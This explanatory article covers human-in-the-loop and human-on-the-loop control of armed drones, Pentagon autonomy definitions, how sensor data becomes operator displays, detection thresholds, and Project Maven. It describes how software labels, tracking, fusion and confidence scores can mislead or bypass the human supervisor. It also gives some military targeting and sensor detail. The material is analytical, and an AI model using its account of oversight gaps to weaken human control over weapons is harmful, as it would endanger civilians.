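# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop supervision of drones, and the operator's dependence on machine interpretation of sensor data

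## What is the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop?

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop supervision are two ways of keeping a person in charge of an armed drone, an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons. With a human in the loop, the drone attacks only if a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, the drone selects and attacks targets by itself, and a human supervisor can stop it. Armed forces, lawyers and campaigners use the two terms to describe how much of the decision to attack stays with people.

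The operator is the person who controls or supervises the drone, whether or not they fly it. Operators usually sit far from the scene and see it only through sensor data. Computers turn measurements from cameras, thermal imagers, radar and radio receivers into images, labels and map symbols. Some software also interprets the data, such as by marking a shape on the screen as a vehicle with 87 per cent confidence. An operator who approves an attack, or lets one go ahead, may therefore rely on a machine's interpretation of what is there. Describing the operator as "in the loop" or "on the loop" does not specify whether they can check that interpretation.

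### What the operator's silence means

The loop is a cycle of five activities. Sensors measure the scene, and a person or a computer interprets the measurements, for example as a tank or a lorry. Next come the decision whether to attack, the attack itself, and a check of the result, which supplies new measurements and restarts the cycle. Engineers can automate each activity separately, so a drone's autonomy is better described as the set of functions it performs without human input (flying, searching, identifying, attacking) than as a single quantity. Two drones with the same amount of automation may have different functions automated.

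The terms describe the operator's role in the choice to attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only if the operator approves, whereas with a human on the loop, it attacks unless the operator stops it. A third term, human out of the loop, covers weapons that select and attack targets with nobody able to approve or stop the individual attack, although people still choose whether, where and when to launch them.

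Silence can have causes other than hesitation. The operator may be busy with another drone, the enemy may be jamming the radio link, or the time allowed may be too short for a person to look at the picture.

Suppose the software on a group of drones proposes 100 attacks in an afternoon, and the operator accepts 70, refuses 10 and fails to respond in time to the other 20. If each attack needs the operator's approval, the drones carry out 70. If attacks go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, the drones carry out 90, including 20 that no person has reviewed. As long as the operator responds the same way under both arrangements, the difference always equals the number of missed proposals, so an operator who never missed one would get the same attacks from either.

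Which default is safer depends on the consequences of not attacking. Suppose 5 of the 100 proposals are mistakes, civilian lorries that the software has labelled as military, and that they are spread evenly, with 1 among the 20 missed proposals and 4 among the 80 answered. Requiring approval then prevents one wrong attack but also blocks 19 correct ones. For a ship under missile attack, 19 missed interceptions could mean the loss of the ship, so the case for a veto is strong. For drones searching a road that civilians also use, 19 postponed attacks seem a small loss compared with an attack on a lorry with civilians in it.

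The remaining 4 mistakes reach the operator under either arrangement. They lead to an attack unless the operator can recognize them as mistakes, and neither approval nor veto power by itself gives the operator a way to do that.

### Where approval turns into veto

The vocabulary comes from control engineering and is older than armed drones. In that field, a loop is a circuit of measurement and correction, such as the one formed by a thermostat and a heater. Engineers described the human operator as a component of such a loop before "in the loop" became a moral demand. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the study of people and machines between 1940 and 1985 into three fifteen-year periods. Researchers first studied displays and controls. They then borrowed models from systems engineering to describe the whole closed loop of communication, decision and control,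 with the human operator as one part of it. In the last period, they turned to computers that help operators decide or that carry out the decisions.

Computers also created a new kind of job, supervisory control, in which people hand tasks to one or more machines and monitor them. The US National Research Council, in *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), observed that automation was producing more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". This could also describe the job of a human on the loop when little is happening.

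The scale that most later writers use comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Nobody could then build a robot that would do such work alone, so Sheridan and Verplank proposed that a computer do part of the task while a person supervises. They set out the possible divisions of labour in ten steps. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reproduce the now standard condensed version in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, and each of its steps implies an answer to the question about silence.

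| Step | What the computer does | If the person says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts |
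| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | The computer acts |
| 10 | Selects and acts, ignoring the person | The computer acts |

At step 5 the machine acts only if a person approves, and at step 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action. A weapon with a human in the loop works at step 5 or below, and one with a human on the loop works at step 6. From step 7 up, the person is out of the loop for the individual action, and the steps differ mainly in what the person learns about it.

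In the 1978 table, as Johnson and colleagues quote it, the computer at step 6 informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The later condensed version gives the human a restricted time to veto. The label "on the loop" fits both versions, but a supervisor with plenty of time has a much better chance of using the veto than one with four seconds. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the table lists functions for requesting, approving and starting an action but none for stopping one, although step 6 depends on it.

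Their main objection is that they doubt a higher number on the scale always means more power for the machine and less for the person. At step 3 the computer does nothing without a human choice, but if it filters the options and the person has no other way of knowing what the options were, it is hard to say whether the person or the computer holds the power. An operator who picks one of three targets on a screen makes a real choice, but has no say over a fourth object that the software left out, or over whether the three were targets in the first place.

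The original table's title confined it to "a single elemental decisive step". A drone attack involves many such steps: deciding where to point the camera, which shapes to mark, which of them to treat as hostile, and when to fire. One step may be at level 5 of the table and the next at level 10, so a single number for the whole weapon, or a single label such as "in the loop", hides most of how control is divided between the operator and the machine.

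*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can choose a different level of automation for each stage. In a drone, acquiring information means pointing the sensors and recording what they measure. Analysing it means turning the measurements into statements about the scene, such as "vehicle". Deciding means choosing a target, and acting means flying to it and releasing or detonating the weapon.

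Two drones can both have a human in the loop, with the same human approval at the decision stage, and still differ almost completely at the analysis stage. Suppose one sends its operator plain video, and the operator searches it, recognises an armoured vehicle and orders the attack. The other searches by itself, marks the vehicle on a map and recommends it as a target, then waits for the operator to press a button before flying the attack without help.

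The four-stage model shows that difference, which the single scale could not. But Johnson and colleagues object that it separates the functions without describing how they depend on each other. This dependence matters a great deal for a weapon, because whoever decides can rely only on what the analysis has produced. Parasuraman and colleagues did not regard the stages as independent either. They held that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An operator who no longer searches the video has a different job, even if the approval step is unchanged.

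Johnson and colleagues also distinguish two everyday senses of "autonomy", which helps with the weapons debate. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A drone that can find, identify and strike a target alone, but does so only on command, is highly self-sufficient and hardly self-directed. Some writers would call such a drone autonomous and others would not, even if they agreed on every fact about it.

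### From undersea robots to weapons

The loop terms reached a wide public through the campaign against autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted robotic weapons by how people are involved in their actions. Human-in-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only with a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Human-out-of-the-loop weapons do both without any human input or interaction. Human Rights Watch presented the division as one already in use, and was arguing for a ban on what it called fully autonomous weapons.

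For that purpose, the report counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. In support, it cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots but warned that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". A campaigner for a ban and a proponent of the weapons therefore agreed that a formal power to intervene is not enough.

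Human Rights Watch applied this condition only to humans on the loop. An operator in the loop can also approve whatever the software proposes, and in the example above such an operator would authorise all four of the mistaken proposals that got an answer. The definitions in *Losing Humanity* would still place that weapon in the category with the most human control. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics concerned with military robots, instead adapted levels from research on supervisory control to weapons. Its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* uses these levels to show how each affects the way people reason about a target.

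### The Pentagon's three categories

In the same month as *Losing Humanity*, the US Department of Defense issued its policy Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Other governments and many commentators refer to the directive's definitions of three kinds of weapon, which do not use the word "loop". The 2023 version of the directive kept these definitions with small changes. In both versions, "engage" means attack.

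An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version of this definition had "a human operator" instead of "an operator".

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, called "human-supervised" in 2012, is designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails.

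A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon on its final approach to the target, provided that the operator keeps control over selecting targets.

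The Pentagon's categories roughly match the terms "out of the loop", "on the loop" and "in the loop", but differ from them in several ways. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security in 2026, calls "in the loop" a rough match for "semi-autonomous" and "on the loop" the closest term to "operator-supervised".

The Pentagon's category of "autonomous" weapons includes operator-supervised ones, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out when it compared the Pentagon's terms with the loop terms. An official who speaks of an autonomous weapon may therefore mean one with a human on the loop, who can stop it, or one with the human out of the loop, which has no supervisor.

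"Semi-autonomous" corresponds even more loosely to "in the loop", because an operator can select a group of targets. The 2012 glossary did not define a specific target group. The 2023 text defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes general classes, such as every tank of a certain model. One human selection may therefore cover a dozen attacks, and the software may time each shot. If the operator does nothing more after selecting the formation, the attacks go ahead. The operator has approved the attack on the group, but has something much closer to a veto, or to no control, over the attack on each tank.

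Just Security gives an example of how this could go wrong. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If it may, software is determining which tanks the commander meant, and a person selected the "group" only in the sense of having seen it earlier, in a different arrangement.

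Homing munitions that the operator does not guide after launch also count as semi-autonomous. The Pentagon relies on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A human selects the targets before launch, but the definition does not require the operator to see what the seeker finds or to be able to call the munition back.

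The definitions also depend more on what a weapon is meant to do than on what happens during an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to" engage only selected targets, and a supervised one is "designed to" allow intervention. A weapon whose supervisor has a stop button but no time to press it may still meet the definition of a supervised weapon, depending on how one reads the clause about unacceptable damage, but Human Rights Watch would count it as fully autonomous. Armed forces can also give an operator more control than the label implies. Just Security reports that the company Anduril marketed one of its drones as having an operator on the loop, though according to its chief executive the operator makes the final decision on each attack. The loop terms describe how a weapon is used, so a change of orders or of a software setting can move the same weapon from one term to another.

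The removal of certain words drew the most comment of any change between the 2012 and 2023 texts. Human Rights Watch noted that the new text drops "human" before "operator" and deletes several references to "control". Dropping "human" changes little, because both glossaries define an operator as a person. The new text also keeps "control" in the definition most relevant here, which requires semi-autonomous weapons to leave the operator in control of the decision to select targets.

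The directive also changed its definition of target selection. The 2012 version defined it as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and the 2023 version defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement. Determining that a vehicle should be attacked is a decision, whereas identifying it ordinarily means recognising what it is, and the 2023 glossary allows the software of a semi-autonomous weapon to identify potential targets. The drafters probably meant that the software identifies candidates and the operator identifies the ones "for engagement". But if the operator only accepts the label on the screen, the text does not make clear whether the operator or the software selected the target. The wording may change again, because a White House memorandum has given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security.

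### Who decided, and who interpreted

DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that how, and to what extent, people keep control of the system matters more than where a human stands in relation to a decision. This goes too far for the 20 proposals that the operator missed, because there the operator's place alone determines the outcome. The drones make no attacks if they need the operator's approval, but 20 if the operator only has a veto. DiNapoli is right about the 80 proposals that the operator answered. The operator could refuse each of them under either arrangement, so the only remaining question is whether the operator knew enough to use that power.

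Johnson and colleagues listed what the human depends on the computer for at the veto step of the 1978 scale. The computer first provides the options, their ranking and the factors that bear on them; then the action to approve, the reasoning behind it and the computer's level of confidence; and afterwards the status of the action and of the surroundings. The list is for teamwork in general, and an actual drone may give its operator more or less than this. But in the list, nearly everything on which a person might base a refusal comes from the machine.

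ICRAC gives an example of the context an operator may lack. A man firing a rifle may look like a hostile target to an operator who reasons only from what is in view, but a quick look around might show that he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats. An operator in the loop who sees only the man and the rifle may well approve the attack, and an operator on the loop with the same picture may well let it proceed. Both would be exercising the authority their arrangement gives them. In either case, a wider view would change the outcome, as would a person who had looked at the hillside before the software reduced it to a man and a weapon.

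"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe who decides on an attack, but not who or what interprets the sensor data used to make that decision. An operator in the loop can therefore depend more on machine interpretation than a supervisor on the loop. For example, an operator who approves each attack from a map of red symbols has more authority than a supervisor who can only veto attacks. But if the supervisor watches the original video and has time to study it, the supervisor is more likely to notice that a label is wrong.

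## How does sensor data become the picture an operator sees?

A drone's sensors produce numbers, which software converts in several steps into the picture on the operator's screen. The early steps, called rendering, make the measurements visible, for example by giving each level of heat a shade of grey. In the later steps, called machine interpretation, software works out what the measurements show and adds a box, a label or a map symbol. Rendering can produce an image too dark or too coarse to be useful, while interpretation can give the operator false information, such as the label "vehicle" on something that is not one.

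Every step also discards information. Operators who know what a step discards can sometimes compensate by asking for a closer look or a different sensor, but they cannot recover the lost information from the screen.

### From measurement to image

A camera's detector is a grid of small elements. Each element measures the light or heat arriving from one patch of the scene and produces a single number. Two objects inside the same patch contribute to the same number, so later processing cannot separate them with certainty.

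The choice of sensor limits the picture too. The Reaper, a large armed drone flown by the US Air Force, carries a ball of sensors under its hull. *‘Looking Through a Soda Straw’* (Queisner, 2017) lists an infrared sensor, a light amplifier, a daylight camera and two lasers. The sensor operator, one of the two crew members, selects the kind of image the crew sees. Switching from the daylight camera to infrared lets the crew find a person in the dark, but they can no longer see the colour of the person's clothes.

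A daylight image looks roughly as the scene would look to someone flying overhead. Heat is invisible, so software has to represent it in visible shades or colours. According to the camera maker Axis, thermal images are usually grey, with lighter areas showing more heat, and colour palettes are optional. Displaying the same image in vivid reds and blues therefore adds no information.

The shades in a thermal image do not stand for fixed temperatures. For a US Army test, Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues (2010), in *New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments*, filmed people with two thermal cameras that were not calibrated for temperature. They had to place four reference objects of known temperature near each person and film them at the same time to convert shades into degrees. A drone crew has no such objects near the people it watches, so it cannot convert shades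 this way.

One of those two cameras recorded 14 bits per pixel, or 16,384 levels of heat. An ordinary screen shows 256 shades of grey, so a simple conversion merges 64 levels into each shade. If the temperatures in a scene span 40 degrees and software spreads the shades evenly across them, each shade covers about 0.16 degrees, and a person 1 degree warmer than the ground differs from it by about six shades. If a burning car then stretches the range to 400 degrees, each shade covers about 1.6 degrees, and the person may have the same shade as the ground. More elaborate software adjusts the contrast separately in each part of the image. This keeps the person visible, but the same grey may then represent different temperatures in different parts of the screen.

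Data from other sensors needs more processing before an operator can look at it. An imaging radar sends out pulses, and a computer calculates an image from the echoes. A receiver that locates a mobile phone produces only an estimated position, which the operator sees as a dot on a map.

### Compression, delay and position

The picture then has to reach the operator, often over a radio link with much less capacity than the camera needs. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, an investigation by a campaigning research group, reports that the cameras US Predator and Reaper drones carried for most of two decades produced images of 512 by 480 pixels. At 256 shades per pixel and 30 images a second, this comes to about 59 megabits a second, but the Predator's first modems could send only 1 to 3. Compression therefore had to remove at least 95 per cent of the data.

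Video compression commonly reduces the amount of data by sending a complete image at intervals and only the changes in between, and by smoothing out fine texture. Most of the data it removes is redundant. But it can easily smooth away a small object that barely differs from the ground around it, and the operator has no way to tell whether a patch of ground is bare or an object there has been smoothed away.

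Signals that travel by satellite to a distant operator arrive two seconds late, according to Richardson's *The Testimony of Drones*. A lorry moving at 60 km/h therefore appears 33 metres behind its true position. *The Disposition of Drones* (Places Journal, 2018) reports that the US Army's operators of the Gray Eagle, a successor to the Predator, work close to the fighting, partly to avoid satellite links, which are expensive and unreliable.

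A computer places the image on a map by combining the aircraft's position, the camera's angle and the height of the ground. An error of 0.1 degrees in the angle shifts the mapped location by about 9 metres at a distance of 5 km, and by more if the camera is at a shallow angle to the ground. CorpWatch puts the error from drift and similar causes at up to 20 metres unless a skilled operator corrects it. When a Pentagon agency collected a week of video data from 80 surveillance aircraft in March 2013, many of them drones, only two in three supplied any location data.

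The map symbol usually looks equally sharp whether its position is off by 1 metre or 20, and 20 metres can be the distance between one house and the next.

Overlays use stored data to fill in the area around the live video. Queisner describes a new cockpit for Predator and Reaper crews, which had not yet been used in combat when he wrote. Its upper row of screens gives a view 120 degrees wide, as if the crew were sitting in the aircraft. Most of that view is a computer model of the terrain, with the live video in a small frame in the middle. The model helps the crew understand where the camera is pointing. But it contains only what its makers knew about the ground when they built it, so a bus that has just turned on to the road will not appear until it enters the live video frame.

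### Looking through a soda straw

Crews compare watching the live picture to looking through a soda straw. Queisner takes the comparison from Timothy Cullen, a former US Air Force pilot who wrote a doctoral thesis on Reaper crews. The comparison is nearly literal, since a straw 20 cm long and 6 mm across gives a view a little under 2 degrees wide, and a drone's camera at high magnification can have about the same view. A person at the scene sees almost everything in front of them and can turn around.

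The view is narrow because a camera has a fixed number of pixels. If a drone's camera is 5 km from the scene and has 1,280 pixels across a view 2 degrees wide, the picture spans about 175 metres and each pixel covers about 14 cm. A person 0.5 metres wide covers fewer than 4 pixels. Zooming in to 1 degree doubles the number of pixels across the person but reduces the area in the picture to a quarter, so the operator has to choose between seeing more detail and seeing more of the surroundings.

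The operator cannot see someone approaching the target from outside the picture until that person is close to it, and may also forget how much is missing. According to Cullen, as Queisner quotes him, instructors told trainees to "become the camera", and experienced sensor operators leaned and strained in front of the screen to look around an object. Leaning does not change what a video image shows. The instructors believed that feeling present at the scene helped operators to concentrate and notice movement. Queisner worries that training encourages people to forget the difference between their eyes and a sensor, and the leaning gives some support to this concern.

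A camera with far more pixels can cover a wider area in similar detail. Richardson describes ARGUS-IS, a US system that combines 368 overlapping lenses into the equivalent of a 1.8-billion-pixel camera. From 20,000 feet, it films up to 10 square miles at a ground resolution of six inches (about 15 cm). This is slightly coarser than in the example above, so the system can show a person anywhere in a small town, but still with only three or four pixels. It also produces far more video than its operators can watch. Richardson says this is why DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sought Silicon Valley's help in developing software to analyse the footage.

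### How many pixels it takes to identify a person

In 1958 John Johnson, a researcher at a US Army laboratory, measured how much detail people need to make sense of an object in an image. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) describes his method. Johnson moved a target away until trained observers could only just detect it. He placed a pattern of bars at the same distance, with the same contrast as the target, and made the bars finer until the observers could no longer tell them apart. He then counted how many line pairs (one dark bar and one light bar) fitted across the target's smallest dimension. He repeated this for harder tasks and for nine targets: eight vehicles or guns and one standing soldier.

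A digital image needs at least two pixels to show a line pair, one for each bar. The last two columns of the table apply this to a soldier 0.5 metres wide and a camera whose image is 1,280 pixels wide.

| Task | What the observer can tell | Line pairs, average of nine targets | Line pairs, standing soldier | Pixels across the soldier | Widest possible view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something is there | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3 | 213 m |
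| Orientation | Which way it lies or faces | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 178 m |
| Recognition | Its class, such as man or truck | 4.0 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 84 m |
| Identification | Its type, such as policeman or pickup truck | 6.4 | 8.0 | 16 | 40 m |

At 14 cm per pixel, the person in the example spans about 1.8 line pairs. By Johnson's figures, the operator can detect that something is there but cannot recognise it as a person. To identify the person as a soldier, the operator would have to zoom in until the picture covered a width of only 40 metres, which would leave about a twentieth of the original area in view.

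Vehicles are much easier to identify. A lorry 2.5 metres high, seen from the side, covers about 18 pixels in the same picture, or 9 line pairs, and Johnson's observers needed 8 line pairs to identify one. So an operator may be able to tell what kind of lorry is on the road while the people around it are specks.

These numbers describe favourable conditions. When Johnson and a colleague, Walter Lawson, revised the criteria in 1974, they treated the criteria as the detail an observer needs to succeed half the time, and they lowered the average for recognition to 3 line pairs. In one version of the formula that Leachtenauer reviews, a 90 per cent success rate requires 1.75 times as many line pairs, and other versions require more. For the soldier, a factor of 1.75 would mean 28 pixels and a view only 23 metres wide.

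Donohue also has reservations because Johnson did not define the tasks, publish his raw data or describe how experienced his observers were, and because he ran the tests in a laboratory with models. The averages for the nine targets are accurate only to within about 25 per cent.

The background can matter more than any of this. Donohue reports experiments by David Schmieder and colleagues, who measured clutter, meaning objects and patches in the scene that resemble the target. To detect a target half the time, observers needed half a line pair at low clutter and 2.5 at high clutter. If their results hold for the person in the example, an operator would almost always notice a figure with 1.8 line pairs on an empty plain. With the same camera, distance and number of pixels, the chance would fall to between 10 and 30 per cent among rocks and bushes of the figure's size.

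The Army later replaced Johnson's measure, which counted only the finest detail an observer could make out, with one based on how clearly all the visible detail stands out. It also gave its observers harder tasks. Boettcher and colleagues asked theirs, most of them active-duty soldiers, to sort people into nine types, including a US Marine, a rural insurgent, a contract labourer and a reporter. The actors who played civilians held brooms and shovels the way the others held rifles, and the reporter carried a camera on his shoulder where an insurgent had a grenade launcher. *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects* (2012) uses "detection" to mean noticing that a person is carrying something, where it had previously meant noticing the person, and "recognition" to mean telling a weapon from civilian equipment.

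A drone operator faces the newer kind of task, which requires finer detail than Johnson's. A rifle is a few centimetres thick, so at 14 cm per pixel it is narrower than one pixel. Heather Linebaugh, a former US Air Force imagery analyst quoted by CorpWatch, said the feed was often too coarse to show whether a man was carrying a weapon or a shovel.

CorpWatch also uses an official scale for video detail, on which the first Predators' cameras rated 5 and telling a man from a woman or child requires an 8. Operators on the US border with Mexico identified their own agents by radioing them and asking them to wave. This works only with people who have a radio and are on the same side. Crews watching a convoy in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010 could not check this way, and failed to identify the women and children in it before the strike. The high-definition cameras on newer drones let operators see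 the same detail from further away or over a wider area, but operators must still choose between seeing more detail and seeing more of the surroundings.

### Boxes, labels, tracks and symbols

Up to this point, a person still has to decide what the picture shows. On the Gray Eagle, imagery analysts in a nearby control room do part of this work. Places Journal describes how they look for disturbed earth, traces of heat and footprints to find buried bombs, then pass on their findings as a finished product, sometimes a 3D simulation. An operator can therefore depend on someone else's interpretation even without object-recognition software, but can ask an analyst to explain the reasons for it, which isn't possible with the software.

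People are also not very good at searching images. Herschel Self, as summarised by Donohue, found that searchers keep returning to likely places, ignore places they have ruled out, and sometimes forget which areas they have searched. They could miss targets in unlikely places for minutes, though the targets were large and clear enough to recognise at once when looked at. CorpWatch cites a 1960s study in which people watching aerial video reported up to five times as many false objects as people looking with the naked eye. One good reason to use software is that it does not get bored or skip parts of the image.

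*Military techno-vision* (Saugmann, 2019) describes a long-standing tension between the ambiguity of images and the military's desire for machines that turn them into facts a commander can act on. A label on the operator's screen meets that desire, but it hides the ambiguity that remains in the underlying pixels.

Machine interpretation usually begins with detection. Software trained on labelled images scans each new image and draws a box around anything that resembles the objects it was trained to find. It treats everything else as background. The operator can still see that background if the video is on the screen, but not if the software sends only the boxes or plots them on a map.

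Classification gives each box a label and a confidence score. The software typically scores every category on its list but displays only the highest, such as "vehicle, 87%". The hidden scores can be informative. One box might score 50% for "military lorry" and 48% for "civilian lorry", while another scores 50% for "military lorry" and has the rest spread across ten unlikely categories. The screen may show "military lorry, 50%" for both, although only the first has a close second choice. An object that isn't on the list, such as an unusual farm machine, may still get the label of the category it most resembles.

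The score is also easy to misread. A score of 87 per cent means that 87 of every 100 such labels are correct only if somebody has checked the scores against known objects and adjusted them to match the results, and only for images like those in the check. Otherwise, the score measures how strongly the image matched a learned pattern.

Tracking connects the boxes in successive images into the path of a single object. If a car passes under a bridge, the software predicts where it will come out and attaches the old label to whatever appears there, which is usually the same car. If two similar cars go under the bridge and one stops, the label may pass to the wrong one, and the operator sees an unbroken line that includes a guess. By contrast, Places Journal reports that US rules of engagement require soldiers in combat to keep a target in sight from identification to attack, and to identify the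 person again after even a momentary loss of sight. An operator who relies on a tracking line may not know that the target was out of sight.

Fusion combines data from several sensors into one symbol. Suppose a thermal camera finds a car on a road, and a radio receiver places a wanted phone within 100 metres of it. Software may merge the two detections into a single red symbol for a wanted person's car. If ten cars are in that area, the phone could be in any of them. The symbol doesn't show the 100-metre uncertainty, the other nine cars, or that no sensor observed the phone inside this one.

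Fusion can also correct mistakes, since a decoy that resembles a tank in a camera image may not resemble one in radar data. Agreement between sensors is good evidence when they fail for different reasons, but the same dust can cause the same error in two cameras. An operator who sees only the merged symbol cannot tell whether its sources were independent.

The line between rendering and interpretation is not always clear. Some image-enhancement software sharpens a blurred shape by filling in detail learned from other images. The result looks like a better photograph, but a straight edge that resembles a rifle barrel may have come from those other images. The added detail is not labeled on the screen, so the operator has little reason to suspect that the software has interpreted anything.

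### What the threshold hides

Detection software gives each possible match a confidence score, and its makers or users set a threshold below which matches do not appear. Without a threshold, weak matches would cover the screen in boxes. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but hides more real targets. No setting avoids both errors unless the software separates targets from everything else perfectly.

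Suppose a drone surveys an area with 10,000 objects that the software might take for military vehicles, and 50 of them are. At the chosen threshold, the software flags 90 per cent of the military vehicles and 2 per cent of the 9,950 other objects. The operator therefore gets 244 alerts, 45 for military vehicles and 199 for other objects, so fewer than one in five is correct. The remaining 5 military vehicles produce no alert, and an operator who works from the alerts never sees them.

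A supervisor can catch false alarms more easily than misses. The 199 false alarms appear on the screen, where an operator with enough time and a clear enough image can reject them. If the drone treated every alert as a target, a human in the loop would have to refuse 199 proposals, and a human on the loop would have to stop 199 attacks in time. For the 5 misses, the operator has no alert to approve or veto under either arrangement. A miss matters even in a system that never attacks by itself, because the same software may be marking friendly troops or civilian buses for protection.

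Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but causes the software to miss more military vehicles. Suppose it then finds only 70 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of other vehicles. The operator gets about 55 alerts, 35 of them right. An operator who judged the software by its alerts would conclude that it had improved, even though it now misses 15 military vehicles instead of 5.

The reliability of an alert also depends on where the drone is. At the original threshold, over a quiet district with 5 military vehicles among the 10,000 objects, the software would produce about 204 alerts, and only 4 or 5 of them, about one in fifty, would be right. With the same error rates over an army on the move, with 5,000 military vehicles among the objects, it would produce 4,600 alerts, and about 98 per cent would be right. An operator who learned to trust the alerts over the army would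 be badly misled by them over the district.

For the same reason, a single accuracy figure is nearly useless. In the original example, the software classifies 9,796 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its makers could truthfully advertise 98 per cent accuracy. A program that never flagged anything would classify 9,950 correctly, giving it an accuracy of 99.5 per cent.

### Project Maven

The best-known attempt to automate this work is Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in April 2017, initially to apply machine learning to drone surveillance video. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Google was the original technology partner and withdrew in 2018 after protests by its employees. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, took over and built a much larger platform, the Maven Smart System.

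Maven now takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals. Software trained on millions of labelled images detects and classifies objects. Yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and areas where attacks are forbidden. Another part of the software proposes a weapon for each target. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, an article about the Pentagon's AI chief, describes a single interface in which users identify targets, compare possible responses and follow the outcome. Maven thus performs nearly every step that turns sensor data into symbols on the operator's screen, and it also contributes to the decision about what to do.

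Maven is now part of ordinary military work. In March 2026 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered that it become a program of record, with stable long-term funding, by the end of September. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story, calls it the US military's primary AI operating system at a time when US forces had carried out thousands of strikes on Iran within three weeks. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that a Pentagon official in September put the number of users at more than 100,000. Tom's Hardware had reported more than 20,000 active users in the spring, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports Stanley's statement that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. The Marine Corps widened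 its own access on 1 October, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

When a single system replaces several, users no longer have to compare separate screens, but they also lose a way of noticing that two systems disagree.

Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, but this leaves open how much of the interpretation the software does. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then in charge of the intelligence agency that oversaw Maven, said that by June 2026 it would begin sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", according to a version of the Tom's Hardware article on SoylentNews. He said people would not take part in producing or distributing those particular reports. A commander could still refuse to act on such a report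 but could no longer ask an analyst what the image had looked like.

Officials usually describe Maven's performance by its output. Whitworth said that it could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware also cites reports that an Army corps using Maven matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people, and that the system helped process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. None of these figures measures the share of labels that were right or the number of targets the software missed. An hour's 1,000 recommendations would include more than 800 mistakes if they were as reliable as the alerts in the example above, and about 20 if they were as reliable as the alerts over the army on the move.

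An error rate would also have to be reported with the conditions in which it was measured. Software learns what a tank looks like from its training images. If most of these show tanks on dry ground in clear weather, snow on a turret or dust in the air changes the pattern that the software matches. A new country may also have a lot of farm machinery that the software's trainers never labelled. Suppose the software there finds 60 per cent of the military vehicles instead of 90, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other objects instead of 2. Among the same 10,000 objects, the operator would get about 528 alerts, of which 30 were right, and would get no alert for 20 of the 50 military vehicles. The boxes on the screen would look the same as before, and the scores beside them might be no lower.

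## Why would dependence on machine interpretation grow with autonomy, and must it?

Some scholars of remote warfare argue that as drones do more by themselves, their operators depend more on machines to know what is going on. Queisner starts from the crew of a Reaper, whose situation awareness (perceiving what is present, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next) relies "almost exclusively" on visualised sensor data. The crew can talk to other people by radio and online chat, but they know the scene itself through the screen. Queisner contrasts this with Colin Powell's use of aerial images in 2003 as evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Powell's images supported a case for a later intervention, whereas a Reaper crew acts on the image while looking at it, so anything the image fails to show can immediately misguide the attack.

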